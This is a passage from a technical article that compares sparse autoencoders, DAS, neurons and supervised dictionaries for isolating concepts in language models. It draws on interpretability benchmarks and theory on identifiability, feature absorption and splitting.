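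The comparison with neurons is a stronger reply to the objection that DAS had an unfair advantage, because it doesn't involve DAS. Neurons are at least as general-purpose as SAE latents, since nobody trained them to be interpretable, and MIB tested both with the same kind of mask and the same examples. If SAEs provided better units for locating concepts, a mask over latents should beat a mask over neurons. In MIB it mostly didn't, even though the SAE mask covered many more directions. Gemma Scope's dictionaries have at least 16,000 latents, while a hidden vector in Gemma-2 2B has 2,304 neurons.

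MIB adds the SAE's reconstruction error back, so whatever the SAE missed about Paris's country remains in the representation and works against the swap. Neurons have no reconstruction error, so the SAEs in MIB might lose to them because they capture too little of each attribute, even if their directions are good. MIB's scores can't show whether the cause is poor reconstruction or poor directions. Poor reconstruction is less likely to explain the result for OpenAI's SAE in GPT-2 small, which preserved nearly all the knowledge of countries and continents at layer 1 and still only matched neurons.

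The choice of method also depends on what the researcher wants from a feature. The scores don't measure whether a feature is small or easy to describe, and a neuron mask that swaps 89% of the vector explains very little even if it scores well. An SAE's latents could be easier to interpret one by one and still be no better for swapping an entity's country, though none of the three studies tested this.

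Reusing one SAE dictionary for many concepts saves some effort, but it doesn't remove the need for labels when the attributes are known in advance. MIB still trained a new mask for each attribute, on about 30,000 examples, and anyone with that many labelled pairs could train DAS instead.

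## Comparisons on variables set by the context

A city's country is the same in every prompt, but the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question depends on the prompt. Clean tests are easier to build for variables that the prompt sets, because an experimenter can combine any position with any letter, or any name with any role. Country and continent can't be combined freely in this way, since every Japanese city is in Asia.

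### The position and the letter of an answer

MIB's multiple-choice questions contain the information needed to answer them. A typical question states that a box is brown, asks what colour it is, and offers A. gray, B. black, C. white and D. brown. The two variables are the position of the right option, which is fourth, and its letter, which is D. As in the earlier example about Paris, a source that changes both the position and the letters distinguishes them.

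Arad and colleagues list the scores of MIB's original methods beside those of the competition entries. The table gives interchange intervention accuracy averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Position, Gemma-2 | Position, Llama-3.1 | Letter, Gemma-2 | Letter, Llama-3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAS | 77% (93%) | 77% (91%) | 95% (97%) | 94% (100%) |
| Neurons | 63% (84%) | 66% (73%) | 84% (99%) | 86% (100%) |
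| Principal components | 52% (81%) | 53% (74%) | 57% (96%) | 65% (99%) |
| SAE latents | 51% (65%) | 58% (65%) | 73% (90%) | 80% (99%) |
| Whole vector | 44% (77%) | 46% (68%) | 61% (100%) | 77% (100%) |

The answer letter is easy to transfer. The answer is already determined by the last layers, so copying the whole vector at the last token also copies the letter. Position is a harder test, and DAS scored highest on it in both models. SAE latents scored lowest at the best layer, below even the whole vector.

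A whole-vector swap can transfer the position without the letter at a layer where the model has computed the position but not yet retrieved the letter. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B, a smaller model, whole-vector swaps reached 99% for each variable at its best layer. Choosing the right layer seems to be enough to separate the two variables in that model, without a featuriser. The separation was less clean in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, where DAS scored 16 and 23 points higher than the best whole-vector swap.

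It may seem odd that a mask over SAE latents can do worse than swapping everything. A mask over neurons can always fall back on the whole-vector swap by selecting every neuron. A mask over latents can't do this in MIB, which adds the base's reconstruction error back. Even if the mask selects every latent, the result is

edited *h* = source *h* + (base error − source error)

so whatever the SAE failed to capture about the position still comes from the base. This probably accounts for part of the low score in Gemma-2, where the SAE also fell short on the letter. It is a weaker explanation for Llama-3.1, where swapping latents moved the letter 99% of the time but the position only 65%, although the best layers for the two variables may differ.

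The amount of data may also matter. MIB has only 110 training questions for this task, which is very few for choosing among thousands of latents, but DAS did well fitting entire directions to the same questions. With 50 questions in each test set, a gap of a few points could be due to chance, but at the best layer the SAE trailed DAS by 28 points in Gemma-2 and 26 in Llama-3.1.

### The carried digit

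No method did well on the carried digit in two-digit addition.

| Method | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DAS | 31% (35%) | 54% (65%) |
| Neurons | 33% (43%) | 47% (58%) |
| Principal components | 32% (44%) | 37% (56%) |
| SAE latents | 32% (44%) | 38% (55%) |
| Whole vector | 29% (35%) | 35% (45%) |

The baseline score from swapping nothing is lower here than for cities. A random source has the same carry as the base about half the time, and in those cases swapping nothing gives the expected answer. When the source is chosen to flip the carry, swapping nothing always fails. If the test contained equal numbers of random and carry-flipping sources, swapping nothing would score about 25%, not far below most of the averages for Gemma-2.

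These models may have no carry variable. A model could add 27 and 64 by combining a rough estimate of about 90 with an exact last digit of 1 to get 91, without representing a carry. Alternatively, the models may represent the carry nonlinearly, so that no set of directions isolates it.

The competition provides a little evidence against the second reading. One entry extended DAS by passing the features through tanh, a function that squashes large values. In Llama-3.1, this raised the best score for every city attribute by at least 6 points. On the carry, it scored 53% (65%), compared with 54% (65%) for plain DAS. But tanh is only one kind of non-linearity, and the carry could take another form.

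The low scores also don't rule out a linear carry feature. In Gemma-2, DAS reached 35% at its best layer, while a mask over neurons reached 43%. Any set of neurons spans a linear subspace, so some linear subspace scored higher than the one DAS found. DAS's training may have stopped at a poor solution, or its subspace may have had the wrong number of dimensions.

### Names and positions in a sentence

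The next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" should be "Mary". Researchers call this prediction task indirect object identification. It involves three attributes: the indirect object (Mary), the repeated subject (John), and the position (which name comes first). Reversing the names in the opening to "When John and Mary" changes the position but not the indirect object or the repeated subject.

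Wang and colleagues had already traced how GPT-2 small does this. Some of its attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, detect the repeated name and its position. Their signals steer later heads away from that name, so the later heads copy the other name to the output. The attributes come from this analysis, which is good reason to think the model uses them.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used the task to compare SAEs with dictionaries built from labels. Their supervised dictionary needs no gradient descent. For each value of each attribute, they compute a vector from the outputs of a group of heads:

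vector for "Mary is the indirect object" = average output over prompts where she is − average output over all prompts

Averaging cancels whatever varies independently of Mary's role, such as the subject's name. Replacing Mary with Anna means subtracting Mary's vector and adding Anna's. Unlike DAS, the dictionary uses attribute labels, but the test is counterfactual. An edit succeeds if the model predicts the same next word as it does with real activations from a prompt where only that attribute differs.

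Each SAE edit removes one latent and adds another, so it is the same size as the supervised edit. Makelov and colleagues chose the latents in two ways. In the first, they searched separately for each edit to find the latents that brought the activation closest to the real counterfactual activation. In the second, they picked the latents whose firing best matched the attribute value, such as "Mary is the indirect object".

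They also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced. Without this check, a dictionary with about 100,000 latents, one for every combination of names and position, could pass by replacing the whole activation in a single edit.

Standard ReLU SAEs did markedly worse than the supervised dictionary. Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, came close to the dictionary's performance, and TopK SAEs came closest. These SAEs did better when the search chose the latents, but this test favors them because the search has access to the activation it is trying to reproduce. An SAE with random, frozen directions did much worse under the same kind of search, so training had produced useful directions.

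The successful SAEs had learned from activations on the task's own prompts. Standard SAEs that Makelov and colleagues trained on general web text were worse at editing, and their reconstructions preserved less of the model's ability to do the task. Two smaller experiments fit this pattern:

- GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1715 to the year 17" with a later year. With SAEs trained on such prompts, exchanging two latents gave the same prediction as the real counterfactual activations 90% of the time, against 38% without an edit.
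- A 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories read about a child who loves an animal and a sport. A supervised edit made the new animal the model's top choice among animals 73% of the time, close to the 77% for real counterfactual activations, and barely affected the sport. With TopK SAEs trained on the general stories, changing up to eight latents did not achieve the full effect.

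An SAE trained on one task's prompts loses much of the reusability that makes unsupervised dictionaries attractive. Its training objective uses no labels, but the choice of prompts still provides information about which variations matter.

### Missed names and split positions

Even the task-trained SAEs did not learn one latent per attribute value. One head in layer 10 has attention that depends on both the indirect-object name and the subject name, and removing either from its input changes the model's preference by a similar amount. Yet in the best of many training settings, Makelov and colleagues found a latent that matched reasonably well for 85% of the indirect-object names but only 10% of the subject names.

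The vectors for indirect-object names were slightly longer than those for subject names. When Makelov and colleagues shrank them, the SAEs learned more latents for subject names, which suggests that the stronger attribute had hidden the weaker one. The main editing results cover edits to the indirect object and the position but not the subject, so they don't test the consequences of this effect.

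The SAEs had the opposite problem with the position, spreading its two values over ten or more latents, each active on a small group of prompts with no obvious common meaning. These groups were more alike across SAEs with different random seeds or training prompts than chance would produce, so the splitting was not just overfitting.

This may also help explain why the search was the better way to choose latents. The search can remove whichever position latent is active on the prompt, while a rule for picking a single position latent has no good candidate.

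### Latents for a name in a role

A latent can match a name and role almost perfectly yet have little influence on the output. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested this on the same task in five stages: stating hypotheses in advance, extracting latents, testing their causal effects, changing the prompts, and using the latents as monitors. The SAE had 1,024 latents and was trained on GPT-2 small's layer 9 activations from 2,000 prompts.

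For each of 16 names, at least one latent was strongly active when the name was the indirect object and nearly inactive when it was the subject. Munigety then removed the ten most selective latents one at a time. On prompts where a latent's name was the right answer, removing that latent lowered the log-odds of the right name over the wrong one by 0.67 on average, from about 3.7. The right name went from about 40 times as likely as the wrong one to about 20 times as likely. Removing a latent had almost no effect on other prompts, so each latent's effect was specific but partial.

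Removing 15 selective latents at once left the model correct on 98% of prompts. Munigety takes this as evidence of redundant pathways, but it could happen without redundancy. The ten most selective latents belong to ten different names, so removing them takes away one relevant latent from prompts about those names and none from prompts about the other six. We would expect an average drop of about 10/16 × 0.67, or 0.42, and the measured drop was 0.39. A proper test of redundancy would remove every latent that responds to a single name.

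More selective latents also tended to have weaker effects, with a correlation of −0.56. The latent for "Sid" was 321 times as active when Sid was the indirect object as when he was the subject, but removing it lowered the log-odds by only 0.34. The latent for "Jane" was 19 times as active, and removing it lowered the log-odds by 1.16. With ten latents, this correlation could be due to chance, and the least selective latent, for "Dan", also had a small effect. But the results don't support ranking latents by selectivity when the goal is to change the output.

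Munigety also reworded the prompts to "After Mary and John arrived at the store, it was John who handed a book to". The latents remained almost as active as before, but the average effect of removing one fell to 0.42. Munigety gives the original effect as 0.67 in one place and 0.89 in another, so the size of the drop is unclear.

The most important attention head, which Munigety had located by swapping its output between prompts, kept nearly all its effect under the new wording. This shows that the model went on using the same component, while the selected latents captured less of what it contributed. The result doesn't compare SAEs with DAS, because a head is a much coarser unit than a latent. An SAE trained on more varied prompts might have done better.

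### Which item belongs with which

A model that reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" must bind each name to a drink or food. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, examined how nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters retrieve such pairs. Take the question "What does Tim love?" as the base. The source reads "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea" and asks what Ann loves. Copying the whole vector at the last token, just before the model retrieves the answer, can have four outcomes:

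| What the copied vector tells later layers | Answer on the base |
| --- | --- |
| Look in the second pair | jam |
| Look for what goes with Ann | ale |
| Look for the word "pie" | pie |
| Nothing they use | tea |

The third outcome could also mean that the swap copied the finished answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked this with a source whose answer, "cod", did not occur in the base. Swapping at this layer did not make the model answer "cod", but swapping one layer later did. The vector at this layer therefore contained a pointer to a word in the text, and the pointer failed when that word was missing.

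In lists of 20 groups of items, position almost fully determined the answer for groups at the start and end, but did so only about 20% of the time for groups in the middle. For those middle groups, the models relied more on the other two signals. A formula combining all three signals predicted one Gemma-2 model's output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Using position alone gave 0.44, lower than the 0.50 from treating every group as equally likely.

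These experiments separate the variables by their effects on the answer. They show that a position feature could fail in the middle of a list even if a method had located it perfectly, because the model often doesn't rely on position there. They don't show that the three signals occupy separate subspaces, because every swap copied the whole vector.

SAE latents have helped predict when position swaps work. *Bucketing the Good Apples* repeated the position test in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct with ten groups and trained classifiers to pick out the prompts on which swaps work. Among the prompts chosen by a classifier given only the position, 90% of swaps gave the expected answer, compared with 98% for a classifier given SAE latents. The latents evidently carried information about the model's state that the position alone did not, though the raw hidden vector might have worked as well.

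### Following the prompt or stored knowledge

A prompt can also contradict what the model has learned, for instance by stating that Paris is in Italy. Whether the model then answers "Italy" or "France" is a variable researchers can try to locate. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) found that, in each fine-tuned model it studied, a one-dimensional subspace in a single layer encodes whether the model follows the context or its prior knowledge. Setting the value in that subspace shifts the model between the two.

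The same direction worked in the base and instruction-following versions of the model, which had not undergone the fine-tuning. The fine-tuning therefore probably didn't create the variable, and the search is unlikely to have just fitted quirks of one model. A single direction can hold far less unrelated information than the subspaces of about 2,100 dimensions that an earlier experiment needed for a carried digit, but its effect on the choice of answer doesn't by itself show that it isolates the variable.

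## What a sparse reconstruction objective does and does not determine

In most of these comparisons, SAE latents separated the target variables less well than DAS did. If imperfect training is the cause, more data or a better SAE design should remove the difference. But in the two-neuron example, the dictionary of combinations reconstructed the activations as well as the dictionary of separate concepts did, and had a lower sparsity penalty. Where that happens, the objective favors the combinations however much data there is.

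### Why unlabelled data leave the axes open

Suppose a made-up network stores a city's altitude *a* in one neuron and its population *p* in another, and that the two are independent and, after rescaling, follow a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution. The hidden vectors then form a round cloud. Its density is proportional to exp(−(*a*² + *p*²)/2), so it depends only on the distance from the centre. We can rotate the axes by any angle θ:

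*u* = *a* cos θ + *p* sin θ and *v* = *p* cos θ − *a* sin θ

Like the original coordinates, the new ones are independent and standard normal, and they reconstruct every hidden vector exactly. At 45 degrees, each new coordinate mixes altitude and population equally, but the hidden vectors alone provide no basis for preferring the original pair.

A sparsity penalty doesn't favor either pair of axes. An SAE could represent the cloud with four latents, one for each direction along each axis. Their total activation would be |*a*| + |*p*| on the original axes and |*u*| + |*v*| on the rotated ones, and both average 1.60.

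Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem goes beyond Gaussians. For any two or more independent factors *z* with a continuous distribution, there are infinitely many invertible functions *f* for which *f*(*z*) has exactly the same distribution as *z*, but each coordinate of *f*(*z*) depends on every coordinate of *z* almost everywhere. If the factors are uniform between 0 and 1, for example, we can transform each into a standard normal, rotate them, and transform the results back to uniform. Exactly the same data could therefore come from a world where the true factors are *z* or from one where they are *f*(*z*). A method that uses only the data can't distinguish these worlds, so the representation it learns must be entangled with respect to the true factors in at least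 one of them.

The theorem assumes independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It places no restriction on how the factors produce the data, which matters more for SAEs. For most distributions *f* is curved, whereas an SAE's decoder can only add up fixed directions. With a linear decoder and independent, non-Gaussian factors, an older theorem from independent component analysis guarantees recovery. So SAEs can succeed despite the impossibility result, but only if their built-in assumptions happen to match the network. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) likewise notes that the theorem ignores structure that real data may have.

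Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets. They found that the random seed and training settings mattered more than which of six methods was used, and they found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels. The models were variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a few coordinates (ten in this study), so the numbers don't apply to SAEs.

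### Assumptions that make a dictionary unique

Sparsity can restore identifiability, meaning that the data and the objective determine the features up to reordering and rescaling. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) considers vectors *y* = *Aa*, where the matrix *A* holds *m* directions and the code *a* has at most *k* non-zero entries. Two different codes never produce the same vector if every set of 2*k* directions is linearly independent. Under this condition, and given enough varied samples, any other dictionary of *m* directions that reconstructs the data exactly with equally sparse codes must contain the same directions.

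The case *k* = 1 shows why. If only one direction is active at a time, the data lie on *m* separate lines through the origin, and a dictionary that uses one latent per vector has to place its directions along those lines. For larger *k*, the proof needs samples from every possible set of *k* active directions. If the strengths vary at random, *k* + 1 samples from each set are enough:

Sufficient samples = (*k* + 1) × (number of ways to choose *k* directions from *m*)

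With ten directions and two active at a time, this is 3 × 45 = 135 samples. With 3,200 directions and 20 active, it is about 10⁵³. No real dataset is that large, so the theorem does not guarantee recovery at that scale, although far fewer samples may be enough in practice. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the guarantee to noisy data, where small reconstruction errors imply small errors in the directions and codes.

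An SAE must also compute the code with a very simple encoder, which can fail even if the dictionary is right. For example, if the three directions at 120 degrees that stood for France, Japan and Kenya have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, projecting the hidden vector onto them and applying ReLU gives 0.3, 0 and 0, so two of the three concepts are lost. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give this example in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. They prove that an SAE recovers the true features when those features are so rare that two are almost never active at once, provided no two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. They find no such guarantee for ordinary levels of sparsity.

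Paired data are a much more direct remedy. In the two-neuron network from the start, two inputs with the same language but different continents have hidden vectors that differ by (1.41, 1.41), exactly along the continent direction. A single pair is therefore enough to identify that direction, which no amount of unpaired Gaussian data could do. However, someone has to know that the two inputs differ in only one factor, which is a form of supervision. Real sentences about Paris and Tokyo differ in many ways. DAS handles this by specifying what the output should be if only the continent had changed, while some researchers train SAEs on paired data instead.

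Language models probably break several of the conditions for unlabelled recovery. Hillar and Sommer's samples cover every combination of active directions, but some combinations of concepts never occur. For example, no city is both French and Asian, and every French city is European. Some of what the hidden vectors contain is also not sparse. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) discusses SAEs for Gemma 2 in which some latents are active on 10% to 50% of inputs and come in pairs pointing in opposite directions. It shows that an ideal SAE encoding a single variable splits it into such a pair when the variable is active more than half the time, so each pair may be the two halves of one dense variable.

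### Why sparsity merges France with Europe

The fact that French cities are always European does more than weaken a guarantee, because it gives the SAE a reason to prefer the wrong answer. Let *F* and *E* be perpendicular directions of length one for "France" and "Europe", and let the hidden vector for a French city be *F* + *E*. An SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

- Two latents with directions *F* and *E*, each with the value 1, have a total activation of 2.
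- One latent with the merged direction (*F* + *E*)/√2 and the value 1.41 has a total activation of 1.41.

Both reconstructions are perfect, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty, which is lower with merging. TopK SAE training also favours merging, because it uses one of the *k* active latents instead of two, leaving the other free to represent something else.

Merging also increased sparsity in the earlier example with continent and language, but it required a separate latent for every combination, which is too many for a dictionary of limited size. Here it requires no extra latents, because France never occurs without Europe. The SAE can replace the direction *F* with the merged one and keep the "Europe" latent for other European cities. The result is absorption, in which the "Europe" latent activates for Berlin but not for Paris.

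This makes the swaps that RAVEL uses fail. Suppose the dictionary has general latents for Europe and Asia, a merged latent for France with Europe, and another for Japan with Asia. To change Paris's continent to Asia, we would swap in Tokyo's values for the two general latents, but those latents are zero for both cities, so nothing changes. Swapping the merged latents changes the country as well as the continent. No choice of latents to swap produces a French city in Asia, although we could still produce one by subtracting the Europe direction and adding the Asia direction.

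Partial merging already helps. If the merged latent takes over a share α of the Europe direction and the Europe latent keeps the rest, the total activation for a French city is

(1 − α) + √(1 + α²)

This total falls from 2 at α = 0 to 1.62 at α = 0.5 and 1.41 at α = 1. Jin and colleagues prove that it falls in the same way whatever the strengths of the two concepts. With TopK, merging frees one of the k active latents only when it is complete.

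Dorrell reaches a more general conclusion by considering dictionaries that no small change could improve. In such a dictionary, for any two latents, each must sometimes be active without the other. "Labrador" and "dog" therefore can't both have their own latents, even if the network represents both. Dorrell tested this on an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of latents. There were violations when the same SAE processed French text, German text or computer code. For example, a latent that detected French loan words in English text was active so often on French Wikipedia that it was active whenever a latent for a grammatical pattern was.

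The absence of a hierarchy among an SAE's latents is therefore not evidence that the network lacks one. However, the proof assumes an ideal encoder and a penalty on total activation, and its conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimal dictionary.

### Dictionaries that are too wide or too narrow

Feature splitting often appears when researchers train a larger SAE. For example, a small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, and a larger one had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. Splitting also follows from Dorrell's condition, because a general latent can't coexist with more specific ones beneath it, but a set of mutually exclusive specific latents is stable. Absorption then amounts to splitting with a leftover category, such as "European but not French".

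The process continues as SAEs get wider. Dorrell makes the earlier point about infinitely wide SAEs precise: with perfect reconstruction, the best such dictionary has one latent for every distinct direction from a central point to a data point.

Larger SAEs can also combine concepts that aren't hierarchically related, like continent and language in the two-neuron example. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for such combinations in real SAEs by training a second SAE on the directions of an ordinary one. The second SAE split a GPT-2 latent for Einstein into components including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

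A narrow SAE has a different problem, which researchers call hedging. Suppose it has room for a Europe latent but not a France latent, and half of the European cities in its training data are French. Half of the vectors are then *E* and half are *E* + *F*. If we ignore the sparsity penalty, the single direction with the smallest squared error is tilted 32 degrees from *E* towards *F*. The "Europe" latent therefore includes part of the France direction, and swapping it would disturb the country even for Berlin. In a similar example, Dorrell derives that a dictionary with a "dog" latent but no "labrador" latent has to include part of the labrador direction in "dog", even if the two directions are perpendicular.

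Widening an SAE can eliminate hedging but makes splitting and combination more likely, so no width is sure to avoid all three. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task.

### Concepts that form curves or regions

All of this assumes that each concept has one direction, which isn't true of every concept. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined hidden vectors from layer 19 of Llama-3.1 8B for concepts that vary continuously or in a cycle. The vectors for ages, temperatures, weekdays and colours lay on curves or curved surfaces (manifolds). Moving a hidden vector gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday shifted the model's output probabilities smoothly, so the model uses this geometry.

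Imagine the weekdays as seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius one. An SAE could represent them in two quite different ways:

- Four latents, for two perpendicular axes and their opposites, can rebuild every point. Bhalla and colleagues call it capture when a small, fixed group of latents spans the whole shape.
- Seven latents, one per day, can each cover their own part of the circle. This is tiling.

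With enough latents, sparsity favours tiling the circle with one latent per day, because the total activation for each day is then only 1, compared with up to 1.41 with four latents. If the SAE uses four latents, the objective barely constrains the angle of the axes. The total activation averaged over the full circle is 1.27 whatever that angle is, so two SAEs with different seeds could learn different axes that are equally correct.

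Tiling also explains why changing one latent can fail. If we switch on "Tuesday" for a Monday input without switching off "Monday", the result lies in a direction between the two days and at a distance of 1.80 from the centre, where no weekday is ever represented. Swapping a two-dimensional DAS subspace avoids this because it replaces the whole position on the circle.

In practice, Bhalla and colleagues mostly found a mixture they call dilution, in which many redundant latents respond to overlapping parts of a shape. They also tested SAEs with 512 latents on synthetic data containing known shapes in 128 dimensions. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents per input and did worse with fewer or more.

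Bhalla and colleagues argue that many negative results about SAEs come from interpreting latents one at a time when a group of latents represents the concept. To find such groups without labels, they fitted a statistical model of which latents tend to switch on together or exclude one another. In the synthetic test, the groups matched the true shapes. But latents in real SAEs often respond to several things at once, which they say makes the grouping unreliable. On their account, the dictionary as a whole can still capture a concept, but a single latent does not mark its location.

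### Recovery tests with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so researchers also test SAEs on artificial vectors built from known features. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each vector from about 20 of them with varying strengths. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and set it to use 20 at a time on average, though no one would know these numbers for a real model. They counted a direction as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8.

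In the simpler setting, all features were equally common. In the more realistic setting, some features were active in one of every 16 vectors and others in only one in about 300,000.

| SAE design | Equally common features recovered | Realistic frequencies: features recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7% to 9% |

The three unsuccessful designs still explained about 67% of the variance in the simpler setting. In the realistic setting, all four designs explained 71%, although TopK recovered about five times as many features as the others. Explained variance is therefore a poor indicator of whether an SAE has found the right directions.

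In the simpler setting, the failures can't be due to a lack of information in the data, because TopK found nearly every direction. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's hard limit on the number of active features leaves less room for alternative solutions. It's slightly surprising that TopK did best, since the true number of active features varied from vector to vector, which BatchTopK can accommodate and TopK can't. The task is also difficult by the standards of compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. According to Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, reliable recovery of a code needs a number of dimensions proportional to *k* ln(*m*/*k*). For this test, that expression is about 101, and the vectors had 100 dimensions.

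The realistic result also looks less extreme once we account for frequency, because the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features. In this test, the most common 9% of features produce about 59% of all activity, and the most common 43% about 99%. TopK probably missed mainly features that were rarely active. This would still be a serious gap for anyone looking for a rare concept, such as a particular small country. On real models, where we can't count how many of the true features an SAE recovers, Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with random, frozen directions came close to ordinary ones on standard benchmarks.

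A smaller test suggests that better reconstruction can even go with worse recovery. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a toy network to compress 32 features into eight dimensions. Each feature was active 5% of the time, and the network represented 22 of them well. Bal then trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the hidden vectors, and counted each of the 22 features as recovered if its direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with that of at least one latent.

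| Active latents allowed | Reconstruction error | Directions matched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |

On average, only 1.6 features were active at once, so an SAE allowed to use 13 latents could reconstruct the vectors from many wrong combinations. In a real model, we don't know how many features are active, so we can't tell which row of the table applies.

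A latent can match a feature's true direction and still have no effect on the network's output. Bal tested this by removing each matched latent's contribution and checking whether the output changed. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of 22 matched latents had no effect because they never fired when their feature was present. In a well-trained one, 2 of 22 had no effect. Some of the latents with no effect matched the true direction almost perfectly, with a similarity of 0.9998.

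One cause was that, in the poor SAE, other latents often activated more strongly than the matching one and kept it out of the top *k*. The other cause, which also affected good SAEs, was that the toy network stored some pairs of features as opposite directions. A latent can't be negative, so a single latent aligned with both features can fire for only one of them. It can still be used to steer the other, by subtracting its direction. Part of this effect comes from the scoring, because a test that required the sign to match wouldn't have counted such a latent as recovering the second feature.

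Bal repeated the audit on a public SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 hand-written concepts. Only seven concepts had a matching latent, and one of those latents never fired for its concept. Seven matches are too few to estimate a rate, but the one failure shows that the mismatch can occur outside toy networks.

### How dictionaries change with size and seed

If the data and the objective determined the features, sufficiently large SAEs would learn the same ones. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. In one comparison, they added each latent from a 1,536-latent SAE to a 768-latent SAE. Latents whose directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, so they carried information it had missed. More similar latents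 tended to worsen the reconstruction because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already had. Some of these resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

The latents an SAE learns also depend on the random seed. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on identical data with five different seeds. They matched latents by how similarly they activate, and allowed one latent to correspond to parts of several others. In one pair of SAEs for a small model trained on children's stories, each SAE had a latent for "mom", "dad" and "my". Nearly all of the first latent's activity (99%) corresponded to the second, but this accounted for only 55% of the second latent's activity, so there is no yes-or-no answer to whether the two are the same feature.

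They then sorted the latents by energy, meaning average squared activation, in SAEs for GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and a 33-million-parameter story model.

| Group of latents | Share of total energy | Share of the mismatch between seeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strongest | 50% | 16% to 29% |
| Weakest | 10% | 28% to 40% |

So the more energy a latent contributes to the reconstruction, the more reproducible it is. This fits the synthetic tests, where SAEs found common features and missed rare ones. The matching compares when latents activate, so it doesn't establish whether two matched latents have the same effect on the model's output.

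SAEs trained from different seeds can disagree because training stops at different imperfect solutions, or because several solutions are equally good, as with the rotated axes for the weekdays. Even two SAEs that agree perfectly could both be wrong about how the network stores France and Europe, because the objective rewards merging the two concepts.

### Fixes that change the objective

Because the usual penalties reward merging, several fixes add a term that penalizes it. Jin and colleagues' method, C²R, measures each latent's activity over a whole batch of inputs. Take ten European cities, one of them French, with every concept at strength 1. The ordinary penalty is 10 + 1 = 11 for separate latents and 9 + √2 = 10.41 if the French latent absorbs Europe. C²R instead squares each latent's activities, sums them over the batch, takes the square root, and adds the results across latents. Separate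 latents then have the lower penalty, at √10 + √1 = 4.16 compared with √9 + √2 = 4.41 for absorption. The method weights this penalty by how similar the two latents' directions are, so as to leave unrelated concepts alone. The reversal depends on the general concept being active often enough without the specific one, which was true of 88% of the absorbing pairs that Jin and colleagues checked.

They measured absorption with words and their first letters, such as a "starts with S" latent that fails to fire on "short". These are averages over five training runs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

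| Design | Absorption score | Latents per letter | Similarity to nearest other latent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BatchTopK | 0.19 | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| OrtSAE, which penalises similar directions | 0.08 | 1.06 | 0.10 |
| C²R | 0.07 | 1.04 | 0.10 |
| Matryoshka | 0.04 | 1.07 | 0.19 |

The difference between C²R and OrtSAE on absorption is within the uncertainty of the runs. Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption. Their reconstructions, which Jin and colleagues criticise, were only slightly worse than BatchTopK's here, scoring 0.960 compared with 0.962 on a scale where 1 means that the model's output probabilities don't change. In Llama-3-8B, C²R reduced absorption from 0.15 to 0.04. In Qwen3-8B, ordinary BatchTopK already had an absorption score below 0.01, so the problem doesn't seem equally severe in every model.

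Identifying first letters is a convenient test because the right answer is known, but it is narrow, and C²R's gains on it did not carry over to its RAVEL score.

Standard absorption scores may also miss part of the problem. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) compared six SAE designs on image representations. Matryoshka designs reduced the cases in which a general latent did not fire at all. But a softer form of absorption remained, in which a general latent such as "tennis" fires alongside a specific one such as "tennis serve" but weakens as the specific latent gets stronger. This resembles the partial merging in the formula above, with α between 0 and 1. Such a general latent would pass a test of whether it fires, but a swap would transfer only part of its concept.

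Building the hierarchy into the SAE didn't solve this. In one design, fixed parent and child latents fired together consistently, but the parents were usually no more general in meaning than their children. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent activations might be more useful than a sparser one without them. But the uniqueness theorems rely on sparsity, and in Bal's toy network, SAEs with more active latents recovered fewer of the true directions.

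## Whether separate features have separate effects

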